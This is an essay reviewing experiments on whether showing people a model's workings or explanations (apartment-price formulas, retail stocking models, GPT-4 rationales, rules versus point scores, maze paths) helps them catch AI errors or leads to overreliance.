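The human-factors study *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that researchers have seldom compared different patterns of AI errors. They could, for example, compare errors people expect with errors that surprise them. Generative AI sometimes fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this pattern makes people rely on it less.

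The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written descriptions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much. Under this system, participants maximize their average payoff by bidding what they expect the chance to be worth, such as 25 cents if they expect the tool to succeed half the time.

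| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success that the bid implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12 percentage points, while the tool's success rate fell by 40. These implied chances are rough, because participants had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so. Some may also have bid less because they dislike risk.

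Average bids were similar whether the tool failed on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after seeing five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange errors as long as the pattern is clear. Calculators, for example, have abilities very unlike a human's, but people know what to expect from them. In the experiment, both error patterns depended on how complex the diagram was, so they were probably about equally easy to notice. The researchers propose making the pattern harder to see, for example by linking errors to unusual characters in the labels or scattering them at random.

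The average bids show how much people wanted to use the tool, but not whether they learned where it fails. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those than for complex ones, and someone who saw the opposite pattern should do the reverse, but both could have the same average bid. To test whether people learned the pattern, researchers would have to compare each group's bids for simple diagrams with its bids for complex ones.

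## Does seeing how a model works help people catch its mistakes?

Few real tasks are as clear-cut as the device task, and in real tasks nobody prompts people to compare a model's rule with what they know. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on whether people catch a readable model's mistakes without prompting. The 3,800 participants estimated New York City apartment prices with the help of a model.

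### Apartment prices with visible or hidden weights

The simpler version of the model used two features, bathrooms and floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for six more features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four groups of participants saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature version, with its weights visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

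Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers picked apartments for which both versions of the model predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. With one exception, the four groups therefore saw the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the training phase, they saw the model's prediction for each of ten apartments, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price. In the testing phase, they went through twelve new apartments without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

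The first ten test apartments were ordinary, but the last two had strange layouts that made the model's price far too high. Apartment 11, the only one for which the predictions were not identical, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.5 million. The formula would give about $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added about $700,000. The researchers had found this weakness by looking at the model's weights, which half of the participants with a model could also see.

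The researchers predicted that people who saw the two-feature formula would be best at guessing the model's output and would follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments than people who had the eight-feature version with hidden weights. They registered no prediction about the direction of the effect for unusual apartments, but they expected visible weights to help people catch the model's mistakes.

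The paper's 2021 version gives these average gaps for the ten ordinary apartments:

| | Two weights visible | Eight weights visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's prediction, compared with the prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Own estimate, compared with the prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
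| Own estimate, compared with the actual price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's output best. But people who saw all eight weights guessed worse than people who saw none, so showing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that readers can use them.

Contrary to the second prediction, people who saw the two-feature formula strayed from the model's price on ordinary apartments by about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature version. Every group with a model was more accurate than people without one, but they relied on it too little and would have done better still by copying its price.

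On apartment 12, people who saw the weights corrected the model less. Their average estimates were $1.48 million with two weights and $1.38 million with eight. The two groups with hidden weights averaged $1.36 million and $1.25 million. On apartment 11, the four groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, but the estimates of people who saw the weights were further from the actual price.

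People without a model gave lower estimates for both unusual apartments than people with one, and their estimates for apartment 11 were also more accurate. Laypeople therefore knew enough about apartments to price these two more sensibly on their own, and having a model raised their estimates.

In the apartment task, people who could see the two-feature formula corrected its price for apartment 12 less than people who couldn't, even though they could see that the formula ignored the number of bedrooms and that the apartment had only one. This counts against Rudin's expectation that people will notice what a readable model leaves out. Psychologists call a case where someone knows an important fact that the model leaves out a broken-leg problem. The name comes from an anecdote about a model that predicts how often a person goes to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken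 a leg should ignore the model.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused people. The results were similar. The model priced apartment 12 at $150,000, and people who saw the weights averaged $146,000 and $136,000, compared with $132,000 and $122,000 for those who didn't.

Participants in both experiments received a flat $2.50. Better incentives might have made everyone check more, but the payment was the same for every group, so it can't explain the differences between them.

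### Estimating first, and flagging unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is information overload. With the weights on the screen, people had more to look at and may have overlooked the strange layout. The other is anchoring, in which a number in view pulls later estimates towards it. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction while giving their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the prediction accurately, so they had a high number in front of them for apartment 12. People who couldn't see the weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the layout, and this lower number may have helped them correct the model's mistake.

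In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's prediction for each apartment alongside their first estimate, and revised that estimate. This time, showing the model's weights did not make people significantly worse at correcting its predictions for either unusual apartment (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85). People again followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, measured either by the gap between their final estimate and the model's prediction or by weight of advice, which is how far they moved from their first estimate toward the prediction.

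Both suggested causes fit this result, because participants had already looked at each apartment without distraction and the number they saw was their own. But the experiment also differed from the first two in its training, which covered three apartments instead of ten and gave participants no chance to watch the model at work before the test.

The researchers collected all the first estimates before showing participants the model because of what happened in a small trial run, where participants saw the model after estimating each apartment. Those who saw the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned that the formula valued a bathroom at $350,000. Learning prices from the model is useful for ordinary apartments, but people may also learn its mistake about bathrooms, and then their own judgment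 is no longer an independent check.

The fourth experiment tested overload more directly. Its 800 participants all had the two-feature version, with the weights visible or hidden, and did not guess the model's predictions, so no such guess could act as an anchor. For half of them, a red notice appeared with each unusual apartment. It pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One of these apartments was the old apartment 12, and the other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

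| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no notice | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, notice | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no notice | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, notice | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the notice, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less on both apartments, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the notice, everyone gave lower estimates, and the difference disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

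### Doubts about information overload

The notice worked best for people who could see the weights, which suggests that many of them had missed the strange layout. It's less clear that they missed it because they had too much information.

In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights corrected apartment 12 more than people who saw two. If the amount of detail were the problem, they should have corrected it the least. Anchoring could explain the result, because the people who saw two weights had the highest guesses in front of them. But the fourth experiment, which removed the guesses, left out the eight-feature version, so it didn't test whether eight weights would then do more harm than two.

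The formula was also short, with only two weights and a constant. Perhaps it drew people's attention to bathrooms and floor area, the only two features it gave a dollar value, and away from the bedroom count that made the layout strange. If so, a formula that included bedrooms might interfere less with spotting the mistake. The notice would help either way, since it mentioned the bedrooms.

Another possibility is that the visible arithmetic made the price look justified. Participants who saw it could check that three bathrooms and 726 square feet come to about $1.5 million, and may have assumed the price was right because the calculation was. This explanation fits the fourth experiment less well, because the arithmetic stayed on the screen with the notice and the difference still disappeared for the larger apartment.

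Besides directing attention, the notice asked people to take the layout into account, which implied that the price needed changing. Some participants may have adjusted their estimates just because of that implication. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record how people reached their estimates. Eye-tracking, or asking participants to think aloud, could show whether people who saw the weights overlooked the bedroom count or noticed it and thought it didn't matter.

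### More information about models nobody can read

Other experiments gave people more information about models too large to read. They still show whether knowing more about a model generally helps people reject its mistakes.

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals in photographs, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographed crowds was larger. Some questions came with no recommendation, some with a model's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and output for that question. Participants could skip the videos in some cases and had to watch them in others.

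Participants' answers to the animal questions matched the recommendations 50.7% of the time when the recommendations were hidden and 84.4% when they were shown. On the crowd questions, showing the recommendations raised agreement from 50.4% to 77.5%. The researchers had chosen the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, and seeing a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks.

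Much of this agreement was sensible, because the models seemed more accurate than participants were on their own. Without help, participants got only 58.7% of the animal questions right. They learned from the videos that the models were right on 72% to 93% of test cases, depending on the type of question. They had no way to know that the researchers had picked so many cases that the models got wrong.

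For some of the animal questions it got wrong, the model gave both answers very low and nearly equal probabilities, a warning sign that participants could see if they watched the video about that prediction. People still followed these recommendations 72% of the time, compared with 85% for wrong recommendations without this warning sign.

The videos did not help people catch errors. Making people watch them raised agreement by 8 percentage points in the crowd task. Agreement rose less in the animal task, and that increase could be due to chance. After watching the video about the prediction, people who knew more mathematics and machine learning tended to reject more of the doubtful animal recommendations, while people who knew less tended to accept more. The same information might help some people and mislead others, but most of these differences were not statistically significant, and the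 most knowledgeable group had only 19 members.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) designed *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* to avoid the problem in Lai and Tan's experiment, where the AI was far more accurate than the participants. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Two tasks involved judging whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the third used the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Participants learned the right answer after each question and earned bonuses for accuracy, including extra payments in the review tasks for scores that nobody could reach by copying the AI.

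People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence did better than people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people with the AI's help were right 89% of the time. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. Explanations produced no significant gain in any of the three tasks.

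On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Errors were especially hard to catch on the admission questions because one of the researchers had written a plausible argument for every answer option, so even the AI's wrong recommendations came with one.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the errors were easier to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious mistakes and became warier of the AI.

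### Do people prefer a model they can read?

People might at least be more willing to use a model if they can see how it works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* tested this with 280 people who predicted how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. The model added up contributions from six features, such as temperature and time of day, each with its own curve. About half of the participants saw these curves. All participants learned that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average, and could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions.

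Before making any predictions, 180 of the participants chose whether to use the model for all 20. Some would have to accept its predictions unchanged, while others could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. Of those who could adjust the predictions, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Seeing the curves made little difference, with 63.9% of the people who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't.

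Only 180 people made the choice, so this result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Participants also saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose, so some may not have studied them.

The choice can't show whether people catch mistakes, because those who turned the model down never saw its predictions. The other 100 participants provide better evidence, since they saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked. Their average error was 97 bicycles with the curves and 103 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are higher than the model's average error of 80, which suggests that their changes made the predictions worse overall.

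### Stocking shops at a fashion company

Most participants in these experiments were new to the task and had little at stake. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied professional allocators at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. If they send too few, the shop runs out and loses sales.

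The researchers ran a field experiment with two models. For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a model they could easily follow, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model they couldn't follow, which used 16 weeks of sales and information about promotions and holidays. Recommendations from both models conflicted with what the allocators had first thought.

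The allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't follow. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that they overruled the readable model even when the two models performed about equally well. In those cases, their changes led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. When the readable model produced a surprising recommendation, allocators tried to work out why. They often came up with a story linking recent sales to the recommendation, decided the model did not account for something, and overruled it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the causes of sales better than they did.

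Participants found less to dispute in the other model. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, and the interviews suggest that this reassured them. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of these two factors.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of readability because the models also differed in their data and in who had worked on them. Some distrust of the simple average was also reasonable, since anyone could see that it ignored promotions and holidays. Rudin hopes people will notice this kind of gap. But noticing it only helps if people can also tell when it matters, and the lost sales suggest that the allocators often couldn't. A cleaner test would give allocators the same model with its workings either visible or hidden, as in the apartment experiments, and involve their colleagues equally in both versions.

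### Screening entries to an innovation challenge

At Tapestry, the model's workings were a simple calculation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of transparency: a language model's written reasons for its recommendation. The experiment was at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity and decided which should pass to the next round.

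One group worked without AI. A second received only recommendations from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail an entry, and a third received recommendations with a written rationale. The 2025 working paper covers 3,002 decisions. The experiment had fewer participants than the roughly 400 planned in the AEA RCT Registry, so the comparison between the two AI groups is based on fewer people than intended.

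An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), reports that AI made screeners nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. People who saw a rationale followed the recommendations more often than people who saw only the recommendation, especially when the recommendation was to reject, but their decisions were no better.

The versions of the paper differ on whether the rationales did harm. In the 2025 conference version, both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes later results in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have passed, and to make fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly rejecting bad advice. The researchers think screeners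 read the rationale instead of checking the entry themselves.

The panel's opinion is a reasonable but uncertain standard, because experts can also misjudge an unusual idea. If the panel and the screeners disagreed about an unconventional entry, only its later success could show who was right.

ScienceToStartup summarizes a large 2026 experiment with a similar result for classification tasks. Explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions, even wrong ones, but did not make people more accurate.

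### Why the results point in different directions

People who saw the apartment model's weights corrected its large errors too little, whereas Tapestry's allocators overruled an interpretable model too much. The findings differ partly because the studies counted different decisions. The apartment participants also changed too many sound predictions on the ten ordinary apartments, so an average over all twelve apartments would have suggested that they trusted the model too little. The Tapestry results are averages of this kind. They show that the allocators' changes reduced sales overall, but the allocators may still have caught some serious errors.

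The two groups also brought different knowledge to the task. Allocators had ideas about why products sell, so they could easily question a three-week average. One might think, for example, that a handbag sold badly last week only because it rained. Few online workers have a view on what a bathroom on the Upper West Side is worth, so they had less reason to dispute the model's figure of $350,000. Seeing a model's workings may make confident people more critical and unsure people more accepting, though neither reaction is appropriate reliance. The differences by mathematical knowledge in the image experiment fit this idea only weakly.

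The innovation screeners' behavior is harder to explain, because some of them were experts and they still followed the AI more when its recommendations came with reasons. This may be because they read a written rationale, which is written to justify the model's answer, instead of a formula, which shows how the model reached its answer and lets the reader judge whether that makes sense. Such rationales are post-hoc explanations, so evidence that they mislead people is a poor argument against short rules and point scores.

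When people see the recommendation may also matter. Tapestry's allocators already had an opinion when they saw it, so they could use what they knew about the model to defend that opinion. In the first, second and fourth apartment experiments, people saw the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who could see the weights may have studied the formula instead of the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price first, and visible weights no longer made them significantly worse at correcting the model.

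Answering before seeing the model's recommendation can't fully explain the difference, though. People in the third experiment made their own estimates first, as the allocators did, yet they followed the readable model no less than the hidden one. Perhaps they cared less about being right than the allocators did, or were less confident in their estimates. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving professionals and laypeople the same model, showing its workings to half of each group, and asking half of them for their own answer first.

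## Do equally readable models lead to equal reliance?

The experiments with apartments and shop stock compared models that people could read with models they couldn't. But there is often more than one simple way to write down a model's workings, so anyone who decides to show them also has to choose how.

### One model as a rule and as a score

In the faulty-device task, the model predicts a fault if a device is hot and noisy, or hot and old. A point score gives the same predictions: 2 points for hot, 1 for noisy and 1 for old, with "faulty" at 3 points or more. So do weights of 2.1, 1.2 and 1.3 with a cut-off of 3.2. The three features make eight kinds of device:

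| Device | Rule | Points (cut-off 3) | Decimal weights (cut-off 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, noisy, old | Faulty | 4: faulty | 4.6: faulty |
| Hot, noisy, new | Faulty | 3: faulty | 3.3: faulty |
| Hot, quiet, old | Faulty | 3: faulty | 3.4: faulty |
| Hot, quiet, new | Working | 2: working | 2.1: working |
| Cool, noisy, old | Working | 2: working | 2.5: working |
| Cool, noisy, new | Working | 1: working | 1.2: working |
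| Cool, quiet, old | Working | 1: working | 1.3: working |
| Cool, quiet, new | Working | 0: working | 0: working |

*Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines a scoring system as a set of yes-or-no features, a whole number of points for each, and a threshold. In the device task, the features are hot (2 points), noisy (1 point) and old (1 point), and the threshold is 3. The decimal version makes the same predictions but isn't a scoring system by this definition.

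Readers may infer things from the score that the rule doesn't support. Giving 5 points for hot, 1 for noisy and 1 for old, with a cut-off of 6, would produce the same eight answers, so the points don't show that heat matters twice as much as noise. Readers may also take the total as a measure of how sure the model is, although a hot, noisy, old device gets the highest total even if a technician has just serviced it and it works perfectly. Readers can use a total to judge risk only if someone has compared totals with real outcomes, as in Rudin's point score for re-arrest.

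Some rules can't be converted into a score that gives each feature one fixed number of points. Suppose devices were faulty if they were hot and noisy, or cool and old. Heat would then have to add points for noisy devices and subtract them for old ones. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) allows points for combinations of conditions, so any decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction) can become a score. Each path through the tree becomes one line of the score.

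Researchers usually treat rules, scores, regression models and decision trees as similarly readable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says there is no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but that people generally agree these forms are comprehensible if they have few parameters. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) criticizes the habit of equating simple with comprehensible, and quotes a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown people find smaller models easier to understand. Even if two models are equally easy to understand, people may not rely on them equally.

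### The same model in two forms

Two workshop papers from 2024 tested whether equally readable models lead to equal reliance. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski and colleagues compared how people decide when using a black-box model and when using an interpretable one. They controlled for people's prior beliefs and measured decisions against rational behaviour to look for overreliance in the stricter sense. They found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, and that the amount varies among models they would consider equally interpretable. They conclude that transparency is not enough for appropriate reliance and is "currently counterproductive".

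If models differ in their predictions as well as their form, either difference could explain why people rely on some more than others. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, avoided this problem by showing people the same model as either a logical rule or a point score. The rule was in disjunctive normal form, a list of "and" combinations joined by "or", like "hot and noisy, or hot and old". People relied more on the score, but the errors they made with it were more serious. When the researchers gave the score non-integer weights to make it seem more complex, people behaved much as they did with the rule.

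Both forms make the same predictions and therefore the same errors. In principle, a reader has the same grounds for overriding either one.

The abstracts of the two papers don't give the number of participants, the options they had, the payoffs or the size of the differences. Without these details, "more costly errors" is hard to interpret, because it need not mean more errors. For example, if 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, people with the rule might accept 10 wrong ones and override 10 right ones, while people with the score accept 16 wrong ones and override 2 right ones. People with the score would then make 18 errors instead of 20, and would do better if all errors cost the same. But if accepting a wrong recommendation costs 4 cents and overriding a right one costs 1 cent, the errors cost 66 cents with the score and 50 cents with the rule.

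It's also unclear how similarly people behaved with the rule and the decimal score, because a real difference between two groups may not show up in a small experiment.

### Reasoning with weights and with trees

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied what people do when they read the two forms. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as poisonous or edible, using six features for each. They then approximated each network with a weighted sum and, separately, with a decision tree. Both approximations are post-hoc explanations, and they can disagree with each other.

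The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted the network's output and then tried to change it by altering one feature. With the tree, students followed the branches, checking each feature against its threshold. With the weights, some did rough sums and ignored small contributions. Others skipped the multiplication and looked at which features were high and whether each counted for or against the answer. One student found the exact arithmetic too complicated and had trouble deciding when the total was close to the cut-off.

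Weights helped in a different way when students had to change the output. One student worked out that the total had to fall by 290 and each unit of height contributed 90, so height had to fall by a little over three units. Students with the tree often moved the feature at the top or bottom of a branch across its threshold. In the device task, the point total similarly shows how far a device is from the cut-off. A device with 4 points has to lose at least 2 to count as working, so removing the noise alone won't be enough.

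In the main experiment, 340 online participants did 40 prediction trials with feedback and then 40 trials in which they tried to change the output. Some saw weights, some saw a tree, and some saw a random mix of the two. The explanation was on the screen in some trials, while in others participants had to remember it. These were the clearest differences between the two forms:

| Task | Weights | Tree |
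|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Change the output for wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Participants in the prediction task would score 50% by guessing. The researchers chose cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so participants who followed it perfectly would score 90%.

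Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People seem to find it easier to remember roughly which features count for or against an answer than to remember a sequence of thresholds. Experiments that compare a rule with a score may therefore get different results depending on whether the model stays on the screen.

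Neither form was better overall. Rawshan and colleagues think the tree did well for mushrooms partly because the features' effects are less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. Yet the planned differences in size, such as three weights instead of six, had no significant effect. This is another reason to doubt that we can judge a model's readability just by counting its parts.

The researchers also built a computer simulation of how people remember and use the explanations, and fitted it to participants' answers. For wine, simulated readers were 73.3% accurate when they looked at the direction of each feature's effect, and 48.1% accurate, no better than guessing, when they did rough calculations. For mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, calculation was more accurate than looking at direction (62.7% against 52.8%). These results suggest that difficult arithmetic can make weights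 misleading even when a reader tries to use them properly. However, the results come from simulated readers, and the experiment did not directly record which strategy each of the 340 participants used.

The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, nearly half of those who took it. Some were probably inattentive, but with so many failing, even models with only a few weights or branches may be hard for many people to read.

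Participants never decided whether to accept a recommendation, so the results don't show which form leads to more overreliance. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, performance on a prediction task was a poor guide to how people used the AI's advice. A person who can add up a score correctly may accept the model's answer more readily, or may see more quickly why it is wrong.

### Features, examples and prose

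Explanations of black-box models come in even more forms. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell compared explanations that highlight important features, explanations that show examples, and explanations that do both. A control group saw the AI's advice without an explanation. The two-part experiment had 274 participants and measured reliance and how interpretable the predictions were.

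No explanation style improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the predictions more interpretable, but people who saw them relied more on wrong recommendations. Casolin and colleagues conclude that differences between the styles other than interpretability affect reliance.

Examples don't always have this effect. In the food experiments, people caught more errors when they saw similar plates than when they saw lists of ingredients. Casolin and colleagues also cite an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify incorrect advice. This may be because people can compare two photographs directly, which helps them notice when an example doesn't fit the case. But a list of features and a set of examples contain different information, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of form as comparing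 the rule with the score can.

Rewriting an explanation as prose changes its form more drastically. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn numerical explanations of a household energy forecast into short texts. They then tested whether the texts helped with five tasks, such as judging how far off a forecast was. But they ran these tests on language models too, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of non-expert human readers.

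Across 2,730 judgments, the texts did not improve accuracy on any task, although the paper reports that they raised the models' stated confidence. In the first experiment, the models classified a forecast's error as small, medium, large or very large. When they already had the numerical explanation and the forecasting model's overall accuracy, adding prose changed their own accuracy from 41.7% to 39.2% and their confidence from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5. Neither difference was significant. The task was hard for them in every condition, since always answering "medium" would have been right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, or 48%.

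The stronger evidence about confidence comes from a control experiment, which traced the rise to the presence of text, whatever its content. In another experiment, the language models seemed to become worse at flagging unreliable forecasts when they read an explanation. Language models don't necessarily respond to prose as people do, so these results are weak evidence about human overreliance. The control is still worth using with people. If participants accept more advice after reading an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, the reasons in the real explanation can't account for the increase.

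### Ease of calculation

Skirzynski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on why form matters. When they used non-integer weights, the score still listed features, weights and a cut-off, but it seemed more complex, and people no longer treated it differently from the rule. Ease of calculation is therefore a plausible cause of the original difference, since 2 + 1 is easier to work out than 2.1 + 1.2.

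Explanations for why easy sums would lead to worse errors are still conjecture. People may assume that the answer is right because they added correctly, as some participants may have done with the apartment prices. When the numbers are hard to add, they may give up on the sum and think about the case instead. An experimenter could test this by having the computer add up the weights and display the total. If the effort of adding causes the difference, people should then rely on the decimal score about as much as on the whole-number one.

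*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect support. In its preregistered experiment, 119 machine-learning practitioners spent about a fifth as much time on the task when they had interpretability tools, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The experiment compared having tools with having none, so it doesn't show that easier tools do more harm than harder ones.

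Other evidence seems to suggest the opposite. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that explanations help when they reduce the effort needed to verify the AI's prediction. The two findings are compatible if an easy score reduces the effort of working out the model's answer but not the effort of checking whether it is right. For example, a participant can quickly add up a device's points but still has to remember that servicing matters.

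Ease of calculation also does not obviously explain the lower reliance on the rule. "Hot and noisy, or hot and old" needs no arithmetic, so it should be at least as easy to apply as the score. People may find "and" and "or" harder to follow than a sum, or the rule may lower reliance for some other reason. A simulation test that recorded speed and accuracy for each form would help distinguish these explanations.

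### Apparent precision

Non-integer weights lowered reliance on the score to roughly the level of the rule. This counts against apparent precision as the main reason people relied on scores, because decimals can make a model look more scientific and so should have increased reliance. Precision may still have had a smaller effect, since the decimals also made the score seem more complex, which may have lowered reliance by more than the precision raised it.

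Four versions of the device score would separate the two effects:

| Weights for hot, noisy and old | Cut-off | Arithmetic | Decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 3 | Easy | No |
| 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0 | Easy | Yes |
| 21, 12, 13 | 32 | Harder | No |
| 2.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 3.2 | Harder | Yes |

All four versions make the same predictions. If reliance depends only on how hard the sum is, people should rely equally on the first two versions and less on the last two. If decimals make the model seem more authoritative, people should rely on the second version more than the first.

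### Noticing what the model leaves out

A rule might make a missing fact easier to notice than a score would. Participants in the device task know that a hot, noisy device is faulty "unless it was serviced recently". If they read the model's rule, they may expect it to end with the same exception and notice that it doesn't. A score looks like a complete checklist, so participants who see three items have no reason to expect a fourth.

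This is conjecture, and it can't explain why the whole-number and decimal scores had different effects, since both leave out the same facts in the same way. But it could explain part of the difference between the rule and the whole-number score. An experimenter could test this by adding a line to the score that gives 0 points for a recent service, and adding "whether or not it was serviced recently" to the rule. If the rule's advantage comes from making the omission easier to see, the difference between the two forms should shrink.

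The advantage might also depend on how participants learned the task. The full truth about the devices can also be written as a score: 2 points for hot, 1 for noisy, 1 for old and minus 2 for a recent service, with a cut-off of 3. Someone who had learned this version could easily compare the model's score with their own and might quickly spot the missing minus 2. The experimenter could teach half of the participants the rule and half the score, then show each person the model in one of the two forms. If people catch more errors whenever the two forms match, neither form is safer in general, and designers would need to know how a model's users already think about the task.

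## Why do people accept recommendations they could have rejected?

In the device task, a participant who has learned the true rule and read the model's rule can tell that the model is wrong about a hot, noisy device that a technician has just serviced, but they may accept its answer anyway. Researchers have proposed several reasons, all of which could be partly true. Checking takes effort, and people may lack grounds for disagreeing. An explanation may reassure or alarm them for the wrong reasons, or they may feel that the AI is responsible for the result. Most of the experiments behind these proposals used post-hoc explanations, so their findings apply to readable models only by analogy.

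### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, not always consciously, between engaging with a task and relying on the AI. Engaging takes effort, whether they do the task themselves or check the AI's answer. Relying on the AI saves that effort, but they get the answer wrong whenever the AI does. If people weigh these two options, they should accept more of the AI's errors when checking is hard and fewer when a right answer is worth more to them.

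The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it that far could see the mistake.

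In the first study, 340 people worked on small (10×10), medium (25×25) or large (50×50) mazes. Without explanations, they accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, where finding the exit unaided takes much longer than following the path.

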